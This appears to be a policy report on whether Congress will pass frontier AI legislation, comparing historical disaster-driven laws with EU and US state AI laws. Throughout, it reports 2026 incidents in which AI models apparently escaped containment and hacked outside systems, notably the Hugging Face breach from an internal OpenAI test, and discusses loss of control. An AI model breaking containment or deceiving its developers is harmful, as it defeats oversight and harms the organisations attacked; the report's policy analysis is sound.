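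An override would be much harder. A quarter of Republican senators and about 18% of House Republicans, or 31 members, would have to vote against their own president. In November the FRONTIER Act had only 11 cosponsors, according to Crowell & Moring, and a new AI safety caucus in the House had more than two dozen members. Both counts include Democrats, so neither is close to 31 Republicans. The Republicans who survived a very bad election also tend to come from safe districts, where a primary challenger backed by Trump may worry them more than a Democrat does.

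Democrats could change the Senate's rules so that 51 votes would end debate. They would then no longer need four Republican votes, but Trump could still veto any AI bill he opposed.

Some bills have become law despite Trump's opposition. In his first term, Congress overrode only one of his ten vetoes, on the annual defense bill, during the lame-duck session of 2020. In the current Congress, a bill to release the Epstein files and a housing package both became law although he opposed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A historically paralyzed Congress faces its voters* (2026). Trump signed the Epstein bill after the House passed it 427 to 1. A president gains little by vetoing a bill with that much support. An AI bill would therefore be safer from a veto if it first passed with two-thirds support, or if it were part of a defense bill that Trump wanted for other reasons.

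Democrats could also align their proposals with the White House's March framework, as Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP. Trump would find it easier to sign a package that gave him the provisions in the framework, in return for incident reporting and audits, than a safety bill alone. But each addition would involve another committee and another set of interest groups, which was the problem with the June draft.

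### What to expect in 2027 and 2028

Past numbers are only a rough guide to 2027. The House has changed hands five times since 1993, and the first sessions afterward produced an average of 101 laws, compared with 141 in other first sessions. But each time, the new House majority also faced a president from the other party, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the turnover or the divided government reduced the total. The cases most like 2027 are 1995 and 2007, when a party had just taken both chambers from the president's party. Those sessions produced 94 and 180 laws.

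The best opportunity to pass a bill is probably the second half of 2027. Sponsors can use the first months of the year to reintroduce their bills and hold the hearings they did not get in 2026. The annual defense bill could then carry a finished proposal through the Senate in the autumn, almost a year before the next general election. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right, even this would be late, but a contested bill seems unlikely to pass much sooner without Trump's support.

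Passing a law is likely to be harder in 2028, because Congress usually meets least in presidential election years and Democrats who expect to win the White House may prefer to wait for a president who would sign a stronger law in 2029. Republicans would have a reason to settle early if they expected to lose, particularly if a deal in 2028 could still limit what states may do. After the election, the party that had won the presidency could wait, while the other would want to pass a bill before the new Congress began on January 3. WilmerHale adds that a major AI-enabled cyberattack could speed up legislation at any point and make more sweeping bills possible.

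A good test of whether elections change votes would be to compare how the same members vote on the same bill before and after an election. The lame-duck session makes this possible, since the membership hardly changes between September and December. If ten senators opposed an AI bill in September 2028 and supported an identical one that December, with no deal or disaster in between, the election would be the likely reason. If they voted the same way both times, the election would have had little effect.

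Recesses need a different test, because they affect bills that never get a vote. Before each recess, someone would have to record which AI bills had cleared committee and had 60 senators publicly in favor. If such bills repeatedly failed for lack of floor time, it would be worth fighting to cancel a recess. In September 2026, no frontier safety bill was in that position.

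## Whether legislatures act only after disasters

Many of the laws that Congress has passed within weeks were responses to emergencies, and people in AI policy often expect frontier AI legislation to follow the same pattern. Some are waiting for a "warning shot", an incident bad enough to frighten lawmakers but too small to be a catastrophe. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) says scholars commonly claim that regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. A good deal of history supports this belief, but it also depends on which laws and disasters people remember.

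### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon published the best-known theory of when governments act. He described three streams of activity that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, experts and advocates work out proposals. The politics stream includes the national mood, interest groups and officeholders. A major law becomes possible when all three streams come together during a short "policy window", usually because an advocate has worked to connect them.

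In this theory, a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for new legislation. Worrying statistics can draw attention to a problem without a disaster, and an election can change the politics. A disaster may also leave the politics unchanged, and someone still has to write a bill. Most opportunities for policy change go unused. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that attention often moves elsewhere before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so the proposal has to exist already.

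Kingdon's theory is easier to apply after a law has passed or failed than before. One can always say that the streams met if it passed, or that something was missing if it failed. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that the theory has also had trouble explaining why so many policies stay the same for years.

Kingdon had used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland defined it much more narrowly. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm or suggest future harm to a particular place or community. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses his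 definition to study Covid.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics. The Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989 did visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did mostly intangible damage, in a field where the two sides were already entrenched, and led to less concrete results. Earthquakes had a community of scientists and engineers ready to argue for safer buildings, while hurricanes had no comparable group and Congress talked mainly about relief.

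Birkland therefore predicts that a disaster will most improve a law's chances of passing when the damage is visible and an organized group already has a remedy. Both conditions are easier to check than whether Kingdon's streams have met.

### Three laws that followed harm

In June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill to replace the weak US drug law of 1906. Cavers, who helped draft the bill, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. The Senate passed a version in 1935 and the House passed another in 1936, but they could not agree on which agency should police advertising. Newspapers mostly ignored the subject, and Cavers suspected they did so for fear of losing drug advertisements.

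In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a useful new drug, dissolved in a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company had tested the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not for safety. It killed more than 100 people in 15 states, according to Ballentine (1981), *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the label said "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

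President Roosevelt signed the new law in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths and five years after Copeland's first bill. Cavers thought there had seldom been much doubt that some law would pass, but the deaths changed what was in it. Manufacturers now had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Cavers conceded that the earlier versions might not have prevented the poisonings. In 1933 the drafters had left out a licensing system, and Cavers still considered one politically impossible five years later, but the disaster led Congress to adopt a limited form of one.

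It did not settle the bill's other disputes. In the last weeks before passage, apple growers, who disliked limits on pesticide residue, were still fighting over how courts could review the new rules. The Federal Trade Commission kept control of most drug advertising.

The 1962 drug amendments began as a campaign against high prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings in 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961. According to *Orphans in the Market*, the original version lacked enough support in the Senate. Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, had caused thousands of birth defects abroad. In July 1962 Kefauver alerted the press to revive the bill, and President Kennedy signed it on October 10, less than three months later.

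By then most of the price provisions had gone. The law's main new requirement was that manufacturers prove their drugs worked, which would not have stopped thalidomide, since it was an effective sedative. Other changes, such as tighter control of experimental drugs, were more relevant to the disaster. Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* points out that the 1938 law had already kept thalidomide off the US market, although the manufacturer had given it to some doctors for experiments. Congress had added the relevant clause after the sulfanilamide deaths, and it spared the country most of the harm from thalidomide.

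Congress had no bill ready when the energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, but it had older ideas to draw on for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules for company accounts. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had tried to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to companies they audited, but it settled for a weaker rule after the firms and their allies in Congress objected.

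Representative Michael Oxley introduced a fairly mild bill in February 2002, and the House passed it in April. Senator Paul Sarbanes had a stricter bill that would create an independent board to oversee auditors, but its prospects were uncertain. On June 25 the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated $3.8 billion in costs. Twenty days later the Senate passed a version of Sarbanes's bill by 97 to 0, adding tougher criminal penalties and a ban on most company loans to executives. President Bush signed the final law on July 30, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy and 35 days after WorldCom's admission.

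The Enron scandal had created demand for a law, and the WorldCom scandal determined which chamber's version passed. This fits research cited by DeLeo and colleagues, which found that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience rather than a single event.

### Three measures that came first

Britain regulated embryo research without a disaster. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilization was born in 1978, and in 1982 the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider what the law should be. Its July 1984 report proposed a licensing authority and a ban on keeping human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament adopted both proposals in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which became law in November 1990.

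Several things made that possible. The Warnock report gave Parliament a detailed proposal, and the 14-day limit was easy to state and to check. Scientific bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority in 1985, so members of Parliament could see a version of the system working before they voted on it. That same year, a bill to ban the research won an early vote by a wide margin, which gave scientists a strong reason to support regulation. Ministers then found time in Parliament for the regulatory bill. The White House accord could serve as a similar trial for a law, if the six companies publish enough for anyone to learn from it.

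The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using people's genetic information against them. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced the first version in 1995, when such discrimination was mostly a fear. A few real cases followed, including one in which a railroad secretly ran genetic tests on injured workers, but none was a disaster. The Senate passed versions unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but House leaders never brought them to the floor. After Democrats took control of the House in 2007, it passed the bill 420 to 3 within four months. One senator's objection then delayed the bill for another year.

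AI safety advocates hope for something similar in 2027, when the House also changes hands. But the genetics bill already had unanimous Senate support and a president who wanted to sign it, and it cost the affected industries little. The law also left out life, disability and long-term care insurance, which was one of the concessions made to reach agreement.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned of the danger in 1974. According to *When have warning shots led to international*, the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years, until scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By then the United Nations had a forum for negotiations, and the manufacturer DuPont had substitutes it could sell at a profit.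 The Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, supported a strong treaty.

Governments had the ozone hole as a warning when they signed the Montreal Protocol, so they were not acting on theory alone. But most of the skin cancers the treaty prevented would have occurred decades later. Governments also signed about two weeks before NASA announced its main evidence that the chemicals the treaty restricted had caused the hole.

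| Measure | First proposal or warning | Adopted | Total time | Time from the main event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | 1933 | 1938 | 5 years | 8 months |
| US drug amendments | 1961 | 1962 | 18 months | Under 3 months |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | February 2002 | July 2002 | 5.5 months | 8 months after Enron |
| UK embryo law | 1984 | 1990 | 6 years | No disaster |
| US genetics law | 1995 | 2008 | 12.5 years | No disaster |
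| Montreal Protocol | 1974 | 1987 | 13 years | 28 months after the ozone hole report |

Six hand-picked cases are enough to refute the claim that legislatures never act before a disaster, though they can't establish an average. The European Union's adoption of its AI Act in 2024 is another counterexample. The six cases also suggest that preventive legislation is slow. If Congress took as long to legislate on frontier AI as Britain took on embryos, counting from the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025, it would pass a law around the end of 2031.

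For each of the three preventive measures, the affected industry or profession had also come to accept the measure or had little to lose from it. Support from the frontier AI industry is mixed. The leading companies say they want rules, but some of their executives and investors pay for campaigns against strict ones.

### The cases people forget

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has had 200 serious accidents and has passed 30 safety laws, 20 of them after an accident. Two-thirds of the laws followed an accident, but only one in ten accidents led to a law. Disasters can therefore seem like the usual route to regulation even when most of them lead to no law. Most writing about warning shots starts from famous laws, so it gives something like the two-thirds figure.

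Disasters often lead to no new laws. DeLeo and colleagues give school shootings as an example, because each side of the gun debate responds by promoting its own account of the problem. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a bill to expand background checks failed in the Senate. Congress did not pass a significant gun safety law until 2022, a month after another school massacre in Uvalde, Texas.

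DeLeo and colleagues count 11 Covid laws that Congress enacted between March and August 2020, and find that all of them dealt with the effects of the pandemic while it was under way and none was meant to prevent the next one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post that favors halting frontier AI development, puts the pandemic's extra deaths worldwide at 15 million to 35 million and finds surprisingly little preparation since, for example in stockpiling masks or filtering the air in buildings. Legislatures could likewise respond to an AI disaster by compensating the victims and funding cyber defense, without placing any new duties on developers.

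The size of a disaster does not decide the response either. The nuclear accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 both received the highest severity rating. *When have warning shots led to international* contrasts the two binding treaties that followed Chernobyl within five months with the voluntary action plan that followed Fukushima. Fallout from Chernobyl had crossed borders before the Soviet Union admitted the accident, and no treaty required it to warn its neighbors. By 2011 such a treaty existed, so there were fewer gaps in the law to fill. In IAPP's *AI risks are here* (2026), the privacy strategist Simon MacDougall says of regulation in general that the biggest event is not always the one that leads to new rules.

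People forget preventive laws that work, because the harm never happens and so draws no attention. "Disaster" can also be defined loosely. Almost any law follows some earlier harm, so someone determined to show that regulation always follows tragedy could count even the railroad's genetic tests as one.

To test fairly whether legislatures act only after disasters, researchers would start with a list of dangers drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. They would then record which dangers led to harm and which led to laws. They could do this for AI now, using the risks that companies name in their safety policies.

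### Whether crisis laws are worse

Even if disasters help laws pass, those laws may be bad. The legal scholar Roberta Romano made the best-known version of this argument in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). Romano examined four of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's mandates. The act required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to their clients, barred companies from lending money to executives, and required chief executives to certify the accounts.

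Most of the studies Romano reviewed found that more independent audit committees did not improve companies' performance, and that consulting work did not make audits worse. Loans to executives often helped them buy company shares, which gave them a stake in the company's success. Romano concluded that Congress had adopted ideas advocates had promoted for years, with little debate about whether they would have prevented the frauds. Romano wanted to make the mandates optional.

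Costs support part of this critique. The SEC estimated that the law's requirement to review internal financial controls would cost an average company about $91,000 a year. In a survey of large companies, the average cost in the first year was above $4 million.

Robert Prentice and David Spence replied in 2007 that Romano had read the research too narrowly. They cited other studies in favor of the mandates and pointed out that the Senate committee had held ten hearings. John Coates, writing the same year, considered the center of the law to be the new board that inspects auditors, which was not among Romano's four targets. In a 2014 review, Coates and Suraj Srinivasan found that compliance costs had fallen and that financial reporting seemed to have improved, though they could not be sure that the law was the reason.

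John Coffee (2012) argued that in ordinary times a small, well-organized industry defeats millions of investors who each have little at stake, and that the investors can win only during a crisis. If so, the realistic alternative to a hasty law is no law, rather than a calmer and wiser one.

Coffee's argument seems right about 2002, since the accounting firms had beaten the SEC only two years before. It is weaker as a general rule, because the embryo and genetics laws passed in calm times. Romano is right that a crisis lowers the standard a proposal has to meet. Congress passed Kefauver's requirement that drugs work because of a disaster that the requirement would not have prevented, although it may have been a good idea anyway.

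The drug laws also have critics. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls them "prime examples of crisis-driven regulatory panic" that committed drug development to animal testing, and notes that thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects in rats and mice. It does in rabbits, so the lesson may be to test more species. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the US market each year had fallen by more than half after 1962. Yet the 1938 clause, written within months of a disaster, is probably among the most successful safety rules Congress has passed.

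Rules passed in haste seem to do the least damage when they address the failure that prompted them. The sulfanilamide clause required safety testing, which the manufacturer had skipped. A comparable rule after the Hugging Face breach would cover how developers contain a model during testing. Much of what has already been proposed in Congress addresses issues other than containment.

### Expiry dates and drafts written in advance

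Romano later proposed that emergency financial laws expire after a few years unless Congress renewed them, so that legislators would have to look at the evidence once they were calmer. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 worked partly this way, since 16 of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. The deadlines forced several debates, but Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

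Coffee objected that expiry dates favor the industry, because by the time a law comes up for renewal, the public has lost interest and lobbyists can win by blocking a vote. The objection has some force for frontier AI, since a new regulator would struggle to hire good engineers for an agency that might close in three years, and a developer might decide to wait for it to close.

Congress could put the expiry date on the parts most likely to go out of date. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations will become less useful every year as training methods improve. The threshold could lapse after two years unless the Commerce Department replaced it, which would force officials to revisit it while incident reporting and audits continued. Laws can also be repaired without an expiry date, as Sarbanes-Oxley was. Regulators relaxed the review of financial controls in 2007, and in 2010 Congress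 permanently exempted smaller companies from the most expensive part.

Drafting in advance has fewer drawbacks. If a model like Heron shut down several hospitals next spring, Congress would probably take up whatever bill was closest to ready, as it did in 1938 and 1962. Any mistakes in that bill would become law with it. FRONTIER's emergency powers, for example, might not cover a string of smaller attacks. A committee could fix that gap in an ordinary week, but nobody may notice it in the days after an attack.

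Congress should also settle the argument over state laws early, because it depends little on what any future incident will reveal and has already split the sponsors of the leading bill. Congress could also pass a law that takes effect only if a specified event occurs, such as an AI agent causing more than a set amount of damage outside a test. Rand Paul and others who want more evidence could help choose the event. It would be harder to decide who declares that the event has happened, since a company or an administration may have reasons to deny it.

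Waiting for a disaster makes little sense for incident reporting, because Congress and the public need the reports to recognize a warning. LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold wants a reporting system "in place before the next major incident".

### What the 2026 incidents show so far

The day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether it would lead to regulation. By December 5, after 137 days and several more disclosures from other companies, Congress had passed no statute in response.

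That is too short a time to conclude that the warnings failed. The sulfanilamide deaths, Enron's collapse and the Exxon Valdez spill had not led to a law after 137 days either, although some other shocks, such as Covid and WorldCom's admission, led to one much sooner. How far bills had advanced by about that point is more informative. The Senate passed an oil spill bill 133 days after the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and the House passed Oxley's bill 143 days after Enron filed for bankruptcy. No frontier safety bill had passed either chamber by December. The House was away for much of that time, though its leaders could have called it back.

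Kingdon's theory explains the delay fairly well. The breaches drew attention to the problem, and several proposals were ready, although their supporters disagreed about which to pass. But the politics were unfavorable because Trump and Johnson saw no need for a law. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have used the theory to predict a similar delay.

The Hugging Face breach counts as a potential focusing event under Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, it had an identifiable victim, and most officials probably learned of it when the public did. But it left little to see, which makes it more like Three Mile Island than an oil spill. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* draws the same contrast between two kinds of cyberattack. A 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline caused fuel shortages and lines at gas stations in the American Southeast, and people remember it. Earlier,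 more sophisticated attacks cut off electricity in Ukraine for a few hours, but hardly anyone outside the security field noticed.

The Colonial Pipeline attack is also a useful precedent for what a moderate warning can achieve. Ten months after it, Congress used the annual spending package to require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks. The agency in charge missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rules, so the duty to report had still not taken effect more than four years after the attack.

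The same post lists conditions that an AI incident must meet to produce a strong response, including that people blame AI for it and want less AI development as a result. The Hugging Face breach meets the blame condition unusually well, since OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible. It is less certain that the breach will make people want less AI development, because companies argue that defenders need the same hacking abilities, so a cyberattack can become a reason to build stronger models. The post concludes that there may never be a warning shot that leads to an appropriate response. However, it sets a high standard for an appropriate response, since an incident that led only to audits and reporting would not be enough for people who want a halt.

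*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it might mean. A senator who thinks of AI as ordinary software would blame the breach on poor security and ask for better passwords. *Warning shots*, another 2026 post, is more hopeful. It observes that concern about AI has risen very fast since the start of the year, and that smaller events, including the breach and the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, can draw attention without anyone dying.

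Both may be right, since the incidents seem to have changed the agenda in Washington more than the law. A year earlier, few members of Congress would have asked to cancel a recess over AI. If the incidents mattered as Enron did, the next embarrassing disclosure should move a bill quickly, as WorldCom's did. If several more pass without a hearing, school shootings will be the better comparison.

### A harm that leaves no second chance

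A law passed before any harm from a particular danger, such as an AI-designed pathogen, would have to rely on tests and forecasts, as the embryo and ozone measures did. A statute passed in 2027 in response to the breaches would follow the usual pattern of American safety laws.

Legislating after a disaster only helps prevent later ones, so it does not protect against irreversible harm. The 1938 law came too late for the people who had taken the elixir, but it protected everyone else, including the families it spared from thalidomide. If people permanently lost control of AI, nobody would be able to write an equivalent clause into law afterward.

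An earlier, smaller warning would have to prompt the law, and it might not come in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year brings a 20% chance of a warning strong enough to prompt a law and a 5% chance of an irreversible catastrophe. The catastrophe would come first one time in five. If the warning came first, Congress would still need perhaps eight months to pass a law, as it did after Enron, and the law might take another 18 months to take effect, as most of the SAFE AI Act would. Including the risk during those 26 months, the total chance of catastrophe is about 28%, even if the law works perfectly once in force. If Congress started now and took the same 26 months, the chance would be about 10%.

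Someone who puts the annual chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would get a total below 1% either way. For that person, waiting for an incident adds little risk and may lead to a better law. Much of the dispute over whether to wait is therefore about how large the risk is. The history of drug laws and oil spills cannot settle that, since none of those disasters could have ended the legislature's ability to respond.

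The sum also assumes that people would recognize the catastrophe when it began. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* notes that humanity might pass the point of no return without realizing it, and might even be content for a while. A severe warning could also come too late to help. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a scenario in which a pandemic keeps governments fully occupied, AI development continues at nearly its usual speed, and investigators never trace the pandemic's origin to a model.

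## AI laws already passed by the European Union and US states

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI without waiting for an AI disaster. Illinois was the last of the four, and Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026, fifteen days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the bill, described it as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

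So legislatures can act early, but it is less clear that they can act both quickly and forcefully. The EU's law is the most powerful of the four and took by far the longest. The three state laws took about a year or less, and two of them lost their strongest provisions before becoming law.

### Five years from proposal to enforcement in the EU

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI according to its use. Software that screened job applicants would count as high-risk and need extensive checks, while a spam filter would need almost none. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the draft placed few requirements on the companies that now build frontier AI.

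ChatGPT was released while the European Parliament and the Council of national governments, which both had to approve the EU's AI Act, were still working on it. The Council settled its position six days later and left most questions about general-purpose AI to future rules. In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy objected to these duties that November, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a deal in December.

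Under that deal, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test and secure those models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold.

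This history supports both sides of the debate over whether legislatures should wait to regulate AI. The EU adapted a half-finished bill to a new technology in about a year, which is fast by its standards. But if it had finished the law in 2022, as some officials had hoped, the law would have regulated the wrong things and needed a major amendment almost immediately.

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The duties for general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

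The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Most of these rules were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products have moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, which were added late, kept their original date.

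### What the Commission may do about the break-ins

The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, restrict it or order it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $40 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.2 billion.

The Commission may use these powers first on Anthropic and OpenAI. In October 2026 it asked both companies about the break-ins by their models, including whether any had affected organizations in the EU. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, although the decision could slip to January. As of December 6, the Commission had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI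 and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Commission might lose a case over the Hugging Face breach, because the Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model goes on the market, and the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act applied. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A fine for the breach alone might also not survive in court because OpenAI disclosed the breach twelve days before the Commission could enforce the Act.

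If the exemption covers these tests, Europe's law would apply to finished models but not to the stage at which the worst known incidents happened. The EU could amend the Act, but its record suggests this would take years. Enforcing the Act is also politically difficult, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### California's veto and second attempt

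California's first frontier bill, SB 1047, was much stronger than the law the state has now. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. Before training a model, developers would have needed safety measures and a way to shut the model down fully. They also would have had to hire outside auditors every year and report incidents within 72 hours. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, penalties could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

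Both chambers passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people would use them, and he wanted rules based on better evidence. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their final report, in June 2025, emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener worked the report's findings into another bill, SB 53, that July. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025.

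AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to January 7, 2025, just under nine months before it became law. It is arguably fairer to count either from when Wiener added the frontier rules, less than three months before they became law, or from the introduction of SB 1047, about 20 months before California had any frontier law.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. If Heron's developer earned that much, it would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it released Heron. Every three months, it would have to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It could not retaliate against covered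 employees who reported serious dangers.

The framework could still be weak, because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Heron's developer could owe up to $1 million for breaking an ambitious promise but would owe nothing for promising less, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer modest promises. It could also rewrite the framework at any time, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety pledge in February 2026, over a month after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prohibited this.

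Legislators weakened SB 53 before passing it. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft required independent audits from 2030 and a protocol describing test procedures "in specific detail", but legislators later removed both. Another draft would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions as technology changed. Under the final law, the state's technology department can only recommend updates to the legislature.

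### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was cut back even more, and this happened after the legislature had passed it. Alex Bores and his Senate cosponsor introduced the bill in March 2025, and both chambers passed it in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

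The amendments, signed in March 2026, mostly replaced New York's text with California's. They removed the annual audit requirement, whistleblower protections, and a ban on releasing any model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). With that ban, New York's law would have been the only one of the three state laws to forbid releasing a dangerous model. The amendments also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

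In exchange, New York gained a new office in its financial regulator that will oversee the law, charge developers for the cost, and write further rules. Cooley notes that those rules could include extra reporting requirements, so New York can strengthen its law without another vote in the legislature. California gave its agency no comparable power.

Illinois then restored the audits. Its law began as a 2025 bill on predatory lending. Senators replaced the bill's entire text and passed it on May 21, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), and the governor signed it 46 days later. The House voted 110 to 0 for it and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

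The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes safeguards for auditors' independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted report. But auditors only check compliance with the law, which mostly means checking whether the developer followed its own framework, not whether that framework is good enough.

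| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposed** | April 2021 | January 2025 | March 2025 | AI text in spring 2026 |
| **Adopted** | May 2024 | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| **Main duties begin** | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
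| **Yearly outside audit** | No, but the Commission can evaluate models | No | No | Yes |
| **Incident reports due** | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Can officials block a model for being dangerous?** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
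| **Dropped or delayed** | High-risk rules postponed by 12 to 16 months | Audits, shutdown capability, larger fines | Audits, release ban, whistleblower section, larger fines | Audits wait until 2028 |

New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists only names, addresses and owners, though the requirement resembles a license. In Illinois, a developer earning at least $500 million that ignored the rule would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus unpaid fees.

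### Why these states moved faster than Congress

Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in California, New York and Illinois, and none of these states requires the votes of 60% of its senators to end debate. The later states could also copy from the earlier ones. Most of the definitions in the New York and Illinois laws match California's almost word for word, so their legislators avoided the argument over definitions that has held up the FRONTIER Act's sponsors in Washington.

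Nearly every Illinois Republican who voted supported the state's bill, so party control cannot fully explain why these laws passed. The laws also required fairly little of the companies they covered. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Earlier preventive laws, such as the American ban on genetic discrimination, fit the same pattern.

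State legislatures passed the stronger bills, California's SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act, but Governor Newsom vetoed the first and Governor Hochul weakened the second. A Democratic Congress in 2027 would face a president much more hostile to AI regulation than either governor. If it passes a frontier law before a disaster, the law will probably look more like SB 53 than SB 1047.

### How the state laws handled the Hugging Face breach

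The breach was the first serious test of California's law, and OpenAI did not have to report it to the state. At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains this. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

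New York and Illinois copied the same definition. They require reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, but neither deadline applies to an incident that developers don't have to report. Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act's definition without the condition that someone be hurt, so the federal bill might have covered the breach.

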